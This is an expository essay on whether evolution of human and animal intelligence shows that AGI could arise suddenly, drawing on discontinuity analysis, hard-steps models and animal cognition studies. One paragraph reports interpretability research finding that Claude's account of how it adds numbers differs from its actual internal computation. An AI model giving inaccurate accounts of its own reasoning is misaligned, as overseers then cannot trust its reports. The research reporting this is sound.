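# Whether human and animal intelligence shows that general intelligence can arise suddenly

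## The two arguments and what "sudden" means

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated kinds of task, including new ones. Humans are the standard example. They evolved from apelike ancestors within a few million years, while life has existed for roughly four billion. The existence argument, made by some writers on artificial intelligence (AI), infers from this that general intelligence could also arise suddenly in a machine. A common reply, the ignorance argument, is that researchers know too little about what produces intelligence for anyone to justify claiming that an AI will arrive fully formed, meaning without weaker but useful versions before it.

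Much of the disagreement comes from the word "sudden", which has at least four meanings in this debate. Evidence that intelligence arose suddenly in one sense can be no evidence that it did so in another.

### Intelligence, general intelligence and AGI

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, whether animal or program. This widely cited definition, which Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus summarise in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, concerns results and leaves open how the agent gets them. A rat that can feed itself in a field, a sewer and a laboratory does better by this standard than a chess program, which does poorly however well it plays because it pursues one goal in one environment.

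How general a system is and how good it is are separate questions, so a system can be general but weak. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts pocket calculators, which beat every human at one narrow task, with the first large language models (programs that learn from text to predict the next word), which were barely articulate but would attempt almost any task. Progress toward human-level general intelligence could come from improving a system that is already general, or from extending a system that is already good to more kinds of tasks.

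The idea also doesn't need a single scale for ranking every mind. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of AI. A page of its online supplement, *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, compares two sisters. If one composes better music and the other writes better novels, the question of which is smarter may have no good answer. But the comparison becomes easy if one sister is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand.

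Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system with general intelligence at about the human level or above. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Legg, who coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. "About the human level" leaves plenty of room, and different groups have filled it differently:

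- The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asks for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.
- Expert surveys often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.
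- *A Definition of AGI* (2025) asks for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts psychological tests of ten mental abilities, and on its scale the OpenAI model GPT-4 reached 27% and its successor GPT-5 reached 57%.
- Burnell and colleagues, who did their work at Google DeepMind, also list ten faculties, among them perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would compare a system with a representative sample of adults on each one and report a profile, with no single pass mark.

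These differences make it hard to agree on whether or when AGI arrived, and therefore on whether it arrived suddenly. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came years earlier, when models first had language. Other researchers whom Musser interviewed think that today's systems still fall short.

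### How developers make AI models

Today's AI models are neural networks. A network consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The weights start out random, so the output is noise. Developers run the network on an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and compare its prediction with the right answer. An automatic procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. Later rounds of training reward outputs that people prefer, or answers that a program verifies as correct.

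Nobody writes down a method for translating French or adding numbers. The developers choose the training procedure, the examples and the measure of error, and the abilities form in the weights. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a small example from the company's own model, Claude. Researchers traced how it adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths that nobody had designed, one estimating the sum and the other determining its last digit. When a user asks Claude how it reached 95, it describes the school method of carrying the one, which is not what the researchers saw. Anthropic wrote in the same article that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

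Developers therefore learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training. Training also loosely resembles evolution, since both make repeated small adjustments that can produce an ability nobody planned. This resemblance gives the existence argument some of its appeal.

### Four meanings of "sudden"

The most exact of the four is the discontinuity. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run course of AI, defines it in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what the past trend would lead one to expect. Its size is the number of years of past progress that the advance equals. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) works through an invented example. A measure has been rising by 2 units a year. It stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800.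 The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and it took 5, so the discontinuity is

200 ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large. AI Impacts (2019) subtracts the years that actually passed, so if a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once, the jump is zero years, because the field has only caught up with its trend.

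A threshold effect is a large change in results caused by a small, smooth change in an underlying quantity. The usual illustration, and the one in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium nucleus splits it releases neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei, which release more. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If the factor is k, then after n generations the number of neutrons is the starting number times k to the power n. A factor just below one and a factor just above one give the following multiples of the starting number:

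| Generations | Factor 0.99 | Factor 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 21,000 |

After ten generations, the two piles of uranium are hard to tell apart. After a thousand, the reaction in one has died out, while the other has about 21,000 times as many neutrons as it began with. A difference of 0.02 in the factor has produced a gap of nearly 500 million to one. The collisions are of the same kind in both piles. Adding a little more uranium moves the factor smoothly from one value to the other, so a plot of the factor alone would show nothing remarkable as it passed 1.

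Growth can also be smooth but fast. If bacteria double every hour, each new count is exactly what the previous ones predicted, so AI Impacts' method would always measure a discontinuity of zero. But ten hours before the colony fills its dish, it covers only about a thousandth of the dish, and a person who looks then and again the next morning will think that something happened overnight. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses bacteria to make this point about AI. The length of task that AI systems can complete has risen roughly exponentially, according to measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

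"Sudden" can also describe a first appearance, when something begins to exist. The number of scooters of a new brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, and since there was no earlier progress to compare with, the jump equals infinitely many years of it. AI Impacts therefore treats such cases separately. Everything that begins has a first appearance, and abrupt progress need not follow. Powered flight began in 1903, yet the airspeed records from then until 1976 contain only one discontinuity of more than ten years' progress, a 19-year jump by a British jet in 1956. AI Impacts argues that an important first appearance should also show up in some broader and older measure. If the first AGI transformed the economy, for instance, the ability to turn resources into profit would also jump, and people have tracked profit for a long time.

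### The clock and the yardstick

Whether a change counts as sudden depends on the timescale it is compared with. A hundred thousand years is about one part in 40,000 of the history of life, so a biologist can reasonably call a change within that span abrupt. But it is also more than a thousand times as long as the history of AI research, which began in the middle of the twentieth century. Calendar time may also be the wrong unit for comparing evolution with AI development. One could instead count generations, rounds of adjustment, or the share of the whole process that the change took up, and each choice would give a different estimate of how long an equally sudden change in AI would take.

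Whether a change counts as sudden also depends on the measure. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were a discontinuity in energy released per unit of weight, equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. The first bombs were not clearly an advance in energy per dollar, though the evidence is weak. The choice of curve to extrapolate matters as much as the choice of measure. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 shows eleven moderate discontinuities if one expects steady or exponential growth, but none if one expects hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

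Tests of AI have the same weakness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that scores how well a system works out what to do in game-like environments it has never seen, without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard procedure, which discards the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% under a procedure that keeps it. As Business Standard notes, both runs used the same model. If a chart placed the 99.9% score after an older model's standard score, part of the apparent leap would come from the change of procedure.

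A definition can make the arrival of AGI sudden even when progress is smooth. If AGI means scoring above the median adult on all ten of the faculties that Burnell and colleagues list, a system that improves smoothly on each becomes AGI on the day its weakest faculty passes that median. By then it may be far beyond humans on the other nine. AI Impacts describes the same effect in self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough in every other respect to be allowed on the road.

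### "Fully formed" is a different claim

A capable system arrives fully formed if no weaker but useful versions came before it. This can happen even if the last step is slow, and a fast last step can also follow weaker but useful versions.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a sudden advance, but the technology behind it did not appear fully formed. AI Impacts calculates that the flight was a discontinuity of 351 years in how fast a military payload could cross the ocean. But the aircraft was a First World War bomber, and aeroplanes had been making useful shorter flights for sixteen years.

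AI Impacts gives the word processor as an example of the reverse case. Nobody can write a letter with half of a word processor. A team might build one at an even pace over several years, without surprising anyone who counted the finished components, and users would still go from having nothing to having the whole program. Someone who expects AGI to arrive fully formed could similarly be imagining steady progress in the laboratory and no useful product until the end.

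### The existence argument, premise by premise

With these terms fixed, the existence argument runs as follows.

- E1. Evolution, which has no foresight, produced general intelligence, to some degree in several kinds of animal and to a high degree in humans.
- E2. The last stretch, from apelike ancestors to humans, was short on evolution's clock and changed the brain only modestly.
- E3. That stretch made an enormous difference to what the species could do, and the difference came from greater intelligence.
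- E4. So intelligence has at least one threshold, where a small change in some underlying quantity produces a large change in results.
- E5. Machines will meet the same threshold, or one like it.
- Conclusion: general intelligence can arise suddenly in machines too.

This is close to the version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which stresses that our ancestors' brains changed one small step at a time. "Sudden" there means a threshold effect. AI Impacts, restating the argument to criticise it, describes a discontinuity in the returns to intelligence, and perhaps not in intelligence itself. The conclusion also varies in strength. "Can arise suddenly" is a claim about possibility, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares, in their supplement, answer "Probably" to the question of whether AI will cross such thresholds.

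Nothing in E1 to E5 mentions the absence of useful precursors. To conclude that AGI will arrive fully formed, a defender has to add something, and the usual candidate is this:

- E6. General intelligence has a simple core, one compact learning method that accounts for most of it, so that whoever finds the method gets most of the ability at once.

AI Impacts lists the speed of human evolution among the reasons people have for suspecting that E6 is true.

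Experiments on animal minds bear on E1. They also bear on E3, because they can show whether humans have more of what other animals have or something new in kind. E3 also depends on cumulative culture, the knowledge that people pass on and improve until no individual could have invented it alone, because a species might owe its success to such knowledge rather than to cleverer individuals. Fossils and stone tools bear on E2, and comparisons of ape and human brains bear on E4. The history of AI systems is the most direct evidence on E5. The development of children's abilities and the g factor both bear on E6. The g factor is a statistical summary of the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others.

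### The ignorance argument, premise by premise

- I1. Nobody understands intelligence well enough to say what produces it, or which parts of it are useful without the rest.
- I2. To claim that an AI will arrive fully formed is to claim that no weaker version will be useful first, and so to make a claim about exactly those matters.
- I3. A claim of that kind has support only if it rests on an understanding of intelligence or on a good record of similar cases.
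- I4. There is no such record for AGI.
- Conclusion: claims that an AI will arrive fully formed are unsupported.

Both sides accept much of I1. Burnell and colleagues write that many debates about human cognition remain unsettled, and Yudkowsky and Soares write in their supplement that we are "flying blind" about where the thresholds lie. But Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite practical lesson, that if nobody can tell how close a threshold is, people should prepare for it early.

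The conclusion is about support, and an unsupported claim can still be true. Anyone who wants to go on and say that AGI will come gradually needs a further premise:

- I5. Where there are no good grounds for expecting a sudden arrival, one should expect a gradual one.

AI Impacts holds a view close to I5 because large discontinuities have been rare in past technology, but it considers the question open.

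The ignorance argument is about whether general intelligence arrives fully formed, while the existence argument, without E6, is about whether it arrives suddenly, so both conclusions could be true. There might be a threshold ahead, with many weaker but useful systems before it.

Psychology, neuroscience and research on how AI models work internally bear on I1. The history of past technologies and of AI itself bears on I4 and I5, and AI's history already includes many systems that were useful well before anyone called them AGI. I3 is a premise about evidence in general. Testing it means asking what a person may reasonably expect of something poorly understood, which experiments on animals or machines can't settle alone.

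## What the existence of intelligent animals proves and what it does not

Few people in this debate dispute E1, the premise that evolution produced general intelligence without foresight. They disagree about how much follows from it. People use it to support three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- General intelligence is physically possible.
- An unguided process can find it.
- An unguided process can find it quickly.

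Humans prove the first claim, that a physical system can have general intelligence, because human brains are made of matter and have it. The only way to reject this is to hold that the brain relies on something non-physical that nobody could build or copy. The philosopher David Chalmers has some sympathy for non-physical accounts of consciousness, but in *The Singularity* (2010) he finds little evidence for this stronger view.

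Humans also prove the second claim, but only in a weak sense. A process "can" find general intelligence whether it succeeds on nearly every planet with life or on one planet in a trillion. As for the third claim, the fact that something exists doesn't show how long the search for it took. That evidence has to come from the fossil record and from other species, and it is harder to interpret than it looks.

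### Chalmers's evolutionary argument

Chalmers gives the best-known careful version of the inference from evolution to machines. By AI he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which makes it AGI in the sense used here. His argument has two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then humans can produce AGI before long.
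3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AGI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to build other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to try. The conclusion is about whether AGI will come, not how suddenly, so it would still hold if AGI arrived after three hundred years of slow improvement.

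The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Chalmers argues that engineers should produce intelligence much faster than evolution did because they can draw on intelligence and evolution could not. He also lists several possible objections. Evolution may have had supernatural help, depended on processes that no machine can reproduce, or needed a history too complicated to repeat or an enormous amount of luck.

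Chalmers repairs the argument by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. If intelligence arose by ordinary mechanisms and without extraordinary luck, it is much harder to deny that engineers could produce it too. But the first premise now includes the claim that no extraordinary luck was involved, so doubts about luck apply there instead. Chalmers finds this claim plausible, but the fact that humans evolved doesn't show that it is true.

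*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quantifies the objection about a complicated history by estimating the computation needed to rerun the evolution of nervous systems. It estimates that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any one time, roughly a tenth of them in insects. Simulating a billion years of this evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. The world's fastest computer at the time could perform 10¹⁶ operations per second.

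Engineers could skip much of this work, because evolution was not directed at intelligence and much of its selection acted on other things, such as immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, this could reduce the work by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Developers of today's AI don't rerun evolution anyway. The estimate still matters for the third claim, because any quick final stretch of evolution built on an enormous earlier search.

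### Why our own case says little about difficulty

If a journalist asks a hundred lottery winners whether they won, they will all say yes. The journalist can't learn the odds of winning from their answers, because the journalist interviewed only winners.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evolution of intelligence has the same problem, which they call an observation selection effect. They describe two scenarios. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce such brains. In the other, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces them. In both scenarios, everyone who studies their planet's past finds that intelligence evolved there, because planets where it didn't evolve have no one to study them.

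### An easy world and a hard world

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose there are two possible worlds, each with 1,000 planets that have life. Intelligent beings evolve on 500 of those planets in the easy world and on one in the hard world. Every civilisation has the same number of members, and before considering our own existence we think the two worlds are equally likely. How likely is the easy world once we take into account that intelligence evolved on our planet?

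| Rule | What one compares | Easy : hard | Probability of the easy world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random planet | Share of living planets with intelligence | 500 : 1 | 99.8% |
| Self-Sampling Assumption | Share of intelligent observers who find that intelligence evolved | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Self-Indication Assumption | Number of observers in our position | 500 : 1 | 99.8% |

The random-planet rule would suit a visiting astronomer who picked Earth at random from the 1,000 planets and then checked what lived there, but we didn't choose Earth that way.

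The Self-Sampling Assumption tells observers to reason as if someone had drawn them at random from all the observers in some reference class. If the class is "intelligent beings", every member in either world finds that intelligence evolved at home. The observation was certain either way, so the probability stays at 50%. (If the hard world were small enough to be probably empty, the existence of anyone at all would count against it. The example avoids this by giving it one civilisation.)

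Under the Self-Indication Assumption, one's own existence is also evidence for worlds with many observers. The easy world has 500 times as many observers, so the odds shift towards it by a factor of 500. This matches the random-planet figure because the number of civilisations in this example is proportional to the share of planets where intelligence evolves.

Philosophers haven't settled which rule is right, and both have awkward consequences. The Self-Sampling Assumption depends on the reference class, which there is no agreed way to choose. The Self-Indication Assumption yields near-certainty from almost no evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that, with a success rate of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, its followers should reject the hard scenario even if all other evidence made that scenario a trillion trillion times more likely. They should also be certain that the universe holds infinitely many observers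 like us, if they initially gave the idea any positive probability. Anyone unwilling to draw such conclusions from reasoning alone needs other evidence, and the timing of evolution may provide some.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and that the Sun's stable lifetime is about 10 billion years. The first figure depends on biology and the second on nuclear physics, so there is no obvious reason for them to be within a factor of about two of each other.

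*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) sets out Carter's reasoning. The average time evolution needs to produce intelligence could be much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, about the same, or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it were about the same, that would be an unexplained coincidence. Carter therefore concluded that it is much longer. If so, intelligence never arises on most planets, and on the rare planets where it does, it tends to arise late in the available time.

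Carter attributed the difficulty to a few hard steps, each of which is essential and, in the words of his later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), "against the odds within the allowed time". The mathematics is short. If a step is very unlikely, its chance of happening within a time t is roughly proportional to t. The chance of completing n such steps in order is then proportional to t to the power n. Among the few planets that complete all n within a habitable lifetime T, the average date of the last step is

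T × n ÷ (n + 1),

and the earlier steps are on average evenly spaced before it. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, applies the formula to Earth. With Carter's T of 10 billion years, a single hard step fits best. Later estimates put T closer to 5 or 6 billion, because the warming Sun will make Earth uninhabitable long before it dies. If humans appeared 80% of the way through, n is 4.

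Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration of the model by the economist Robin Hanson. A person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. We consider only the attempts in which the person opens all five in time. In a typical success, the three hardest locks take perhaps 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours, so the times don't reveal which lock was which. Replacing one of these three with a lock that takes a million years on average would give about the same times.

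So the time a step took on a successful planet reveals very little about how difficult it was. This weakens the argument that human intelligence must have been easy to find because it came quickly. The model also treats each step as instantaneous once it happens, so a change can be both abrupt and extremely improbable. Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model that at most one hard step is likely in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, but one would be enough to make human intelligence hard to find. A forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, describes how such a step might have happened. In its account, a crude mental component evolved in the ordinary way alongside the rest of the brain, until sheer luck, which engineers could not count on, supplied a far better replacement.

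### The 2025 reassessment

Mills and colleagues, a team of earth scientists and astronomers, argue that there may have been no hard steps. The usual candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. People call these steps improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once, but the team gives other explanations for why they seem unique.

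An event may appear to have happened only once because evidence of other cases has been lost. More than a billion years ago, in the ancestors of algae and plants, a complex cell captured a photosynthetic bacterium and turned it into a permanent working part. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* seems to have done it again about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would not know about them. An event may also happen only once because whoever comes first takes the available living space and prevents a second attempt. Humans may have done this to their rivals.

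The team attributes the late arrival of humans to oxygen levels. People need air with more than half of today's oxygen level, and Earth has reliably had that for only about the last 400 million years, or about 9% of its history. If Earth stays habitable for roughly another billion years, humans appeared less than a third of the way through the period that suited them. By that measure humans did not arrive late, and Carter's coincidence is much weaker.

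Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the model. Hanson grants in his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025), that any of the steps might have waited for the right conditions. But he thinks this doesn't explain why the great transitions are spaced roughly evenly, by about as much time as Earth has left, or why the universe looks empty. The spacing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Watson, for one, uses it to decide which events count as candidates.

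Watson accepts part of the criticism. When he adds about 1.5 billion years of delays, during which the planet was still changing and the next step could not occur, the best fit falls from four hard steps to between two and three. He still counts human intelligence as a hard step because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years.

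Telescopes may help decide the matter. Without hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old planets with life, whereas Watson expects almost no such atmospheres. But even if Mills and colleagues are right, their account makes intelligence likely over hundreds of millions of years, which lends little support to the claim that an unguided process produces it quickly.

### Intelligence outside the human line

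Intelligence in other animals is better evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve than human intelligence is. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but they need not find that it also evolved separately in other animals, such as crows. These separate cases are therefore informative even under the Self-Sampling Assumption.

Shulman and Bostrom give approximate dates for when several lineages separated from ours. The review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* gives a slightly older date for crows and parrots, and Lefebvre's *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (2013) gives the date for capuchins, a group of South American monkeys.

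| Lineage | Last common ancestor with humans | Examples of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, tool use, visual communication |
| Crows and parrots | 300 to 324 million years ago | Making tools; crows also hide food deceptively |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, number sense |
| Capuchin monkeys | More than 40 million years ago | Tool use, frequent new behaviours |

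The octopus is the most striking case, because the ancestor it shares with us was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

Lefebvre reviews broader evidence from counts of published reports in which animals did something new, such as the blue tits seen opening milk bottles near Southampton in 1921. Corrected for how much researchers study each group, the count for ravens and crows is more than eight standard deviations above the average for birds. Among primates, a high rate of innovation seems to have evolved separately three or four times, including in great apes and in capuchins. The reports are anecdotes, but the counts agree with laboratory tests. The species that innovate most also tend to use the most tools, and some researchers attribute this correlation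 to a g factor in animals.

The dates give the maximum time each lineage had to evolve its present abilities from those of the shared ancestor, but nobody knows how much of that time it needed. Even the capuchins' 40 million years is more than six times as long as the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Separate evolution is therefore good evidence that an unguided process can produce complex cognition repeatedly, but weak evidence that it does so quickly.

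To add this evidence to the worked example, suppose that clever animals outside the observers' own lineage appear on nine in ten inhabited planets in the easy world and one in ten in the hard world. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, seeing crows and octopuses then raises the probability of the easy world from 50% to 90%. But if the difficult part lies beyond the level of a crow, animals as clever as crows are equally common in both worlds, and the probability stays at 50%.

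### Similar abilities from different brains

Mammals and birds evolved separately, and their brains are organized differently. In both, much of learning and problem-solving happens in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Most of the mammalian pallium is the neocortex, a sheet with six layers, while in birds the cells mostly sit in clusters. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, crows and parrots nevertheless match great apes on cognitive tests, with brains that weigh 1 to 25 grams, compared with about 400 for a chimpanzee's.

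The same review lists four features that seem necessary for complex cognition in birds and that evolved separately from their mammalian counterparts. Birds have many neurons for combining information, and the areas that contain them receive a rich supply of dopamine, a signalling chemical. Birds also have a region that works like the prefrontal cortex, which mammals use for planning and control, and a pattern of neural activity that holds information in working memory. If two lineages reached the same four features from such different anatomy, there may be few good ways to produce complex cognition, but it doesn't require the six-layered cortex found in mammals.

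Bird and mammal brains differ less than anatomists once believed. *Conscious birds* describes a study that used polarised light to map nerve fibres in the bird pallium. The researchers found layers and columns much like those of the cortex, though only in the areas that handle the senses. In *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced the connections between two visual areas in pigeons. These connections run in both directions but mostly forward, so a bird can process what it sees in successive stages without a mammal's cortex.

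Birds and mammals also started with many of the same parts. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026) notes that cell types in vertebrate forebrains have changed far less than their arrangement. Shulman and Bostrom had raised a similar worry about the octopus. Eyes evolved many times, but all of them use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that a common ancestor already had. Likewise, the ancestor we share with octopuses, a worm, already had neurons, and evolving neurons may have been the unlikely step. Some less visible feature of that worm may also have made large brains possible later. What evolved separately after the worm can't show how hard it was for the worm itself to evolve.

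The existence of intelligent animals also doesn't show how hard it is to evolve human-level intelligence from the level of crows and apes, because no other living lineage has reached the human level. In slides on the subject, Shulman allows that this step might be easy or might be one more hard one. He adds that an animal brain may be clever in a way that evolution cannot extend, much as a chess program's methods are little use for anything else.

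The absence of a second human-level species does not prove that the last step to human-level intelligence was hard. If the first such species usually takes over the planet, it will be alone however easy that step was. General intelligence may also be rare because it is seldom worth the energy it requires. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, points out that the human brain is about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy at rest, while horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without such a brain. Natural selection may have done little to favor general intelligence during most of the time it took to evolve.

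## Whether human and animal minds differ in degree or in kind

An animal can do something clever without having general intelligence. Before a digging wasp puts its larva into a hole, it measures the hole in a fixed series of steps, and if something interrupts it, it has to start again from the first step. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) uses the wasp as an example of behaviour that looks reasoned but comes from an inflexible routine. A crow's skill at hiding food might be a more elaborate routine of the same sort. So E1, the premise that evolution produced general intelligence to some degree in several kinds of animal, needs more support than a list of impressive feats. A common test is whether the animals that do well at one task also do well at others.

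### How researchers extract a g factor

To look for a g factor, researchers give the same tests to many individuals and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise and fall together. Researchers then use factor analysis to find one hypothetical score per individual that accounts for as much of the pattern of correlations as possible. If every test correlates positively with this score, they call it a g factor. A test's correlation with the factor is called its loading, and the square of the loading is the share of the variation in that test that the factor explains, so a loading of 0.5 means that the factor explains 25%. In humans, g typically explains about 40% of the variation across a set of tests.

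Suppose there are six tests and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. In the commonest version of the method, the first factor explains

(1 + 5 × 0.3) ÷ 6 = 42%.

If six tests are uncorrelated, the formula still gives 1 ÷ 6, or 17%, because a factor can always account for one test by itself. In a small sample, chance correlations raise the figure further. A g factor that explains 30% of the variation among a dozen animals on six tests is therefore much weaker evidence than it sounds.

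### Mice, monkeys and birds

Burkart and colleagues collected the studies that had looked for g within a single species. For cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, the evidence comes from Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*. These are some of the results:

| Animals | Number tested | Variation explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|
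| Mice | 241 | 38% |
| Mice | 56 | 38% |
| Mice | 60 | 19% (no g found) |
| Tamarins | 22 | 6% to 29%, depending on the task |
| Bowerbirds | 21 | 27.5% |
| Bowerbirds | 11 | 44% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 34% |

The mouse evidence is the strongest, because the samples are larger and many studies agree. Researchers have also checked some mundane explanations for g. In one group of 43 mice, g was unrelated to running speed, balance or direct measures of fear. In another study, mice with a higher g were better at working out what a new item meant by ruling out the familiar ones. But Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, object that the mouse tests nearly all involve navigation, and that similar tests naturally produce similar scores.

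The tamarins faced a wider range of 11 tasks, including reaching around a transparent barrier, telling numbers apart and getting food out of a puzzle. The loadings were all positive but ranged only from 0.25 to 0.54. For any two monkeys, estimated g correctly predicted which would do better on a task 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Studies of chimpanzees disagree about whether they have a general intelligence factor, or g. An analysis of 106 chimpanzees found two separate factors and no g. A later analysis of 99 found g, and retesting 86 of them two years later gave similar results. Statistical choices explain some of the disagreement. Burkart and colleagues point out that one standard way of presenting the later data makes g seem to disappear.

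Amici and colleagues tested whether some species are better than others at everything. They compared 99 animals from seven species of apes and monkeys on 17 tasks of four kinds: self-restraint, memory, keeping track of hidden food as it moved, and choosing which cloth or string to pull to get food. Overall differences between species accounted for 17% of the variation in performance, and another 17% came from species being better at some kinds of task than at others. Spider monkeys did best with the cloths and strings, and orangutans did best at self-restraint. The great apes did not do better than the monkeys overall. Differences between individuals of the same species explained less than 4%, though some tasks gave each animal only one trial, so such differences would have been hard to detect.

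Burkart and colleagues list this study as evidence against a general factor, but Amici and colleagues, who conducted it, drew a milder conclusion, that general and specialised abilities can coexist.

### What a g factor can't show

A g factor describes how the members of a population differ, so it doesn't measure how general any one animal's mind is. Suppose a hundred phones of the same model have batteries that have aged differently. The camera, map and calculator are separate programs, but a worn battery slows them all. Speed tests would produce a strong g factor, because a phone that was slow at one task would be slow at the others, even though no phone contains a general-purpose problem solver. A hundred identical new phones would produce no g factor, however versatile they were, because they would have no differences to correlate. Banerjee and colleagues make the same distinction and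 accept that a g factor could appear among animals whose minds are made entirely of specialised parts.

Two commentaries on the review by Burkart and colleagues suggest possible causes of a g factor other than general intelligence. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch argue that a harmful mutation will often damage several abilities at once, so most species should have a g factor whether or not they have general intelligence. Ruben Arslan and colleagues add that people with high test scores also tend to be taller and healthier, which suggests causes that act on the whole body. They also note that nobody using good methods and a large enough sample has yet failed to find g. Without such a negative result, it is hard to know what finding g means.

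Better evidence for E1 comes from how animals learn. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) reviews experiments in which an animal chooses between two objects, such as a cylinder and a cube, one of which earns food. Once the animal has learned which one, the experimenter presents two new objects. Many primates solve each new pair faster than the last. What they learned about the earlier objects doesn't tell them which new one earns food, so they must have learned something about how to solve this kind of problem. Apes improve faster than African and Asian monkeys, which improve faster than lemurs and their relatives. This is a modest form of general intelligence, which is enough for E1.

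### Relations between relations

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue that the evidence shows a difference in kind. They agree that animals learn relations they can perceive, such as that two shapes look alike, but argue that only humans reason about relations between relations. For example, a preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

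Some animals seem to pass a test of this ability. The experimenter shows a pair of identical objects, AA, and the animal has to choose BB over CD. After a pair of different objects, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have succeeded with pairs, and baboons and pigeons have succeeded with larger sets of objects.

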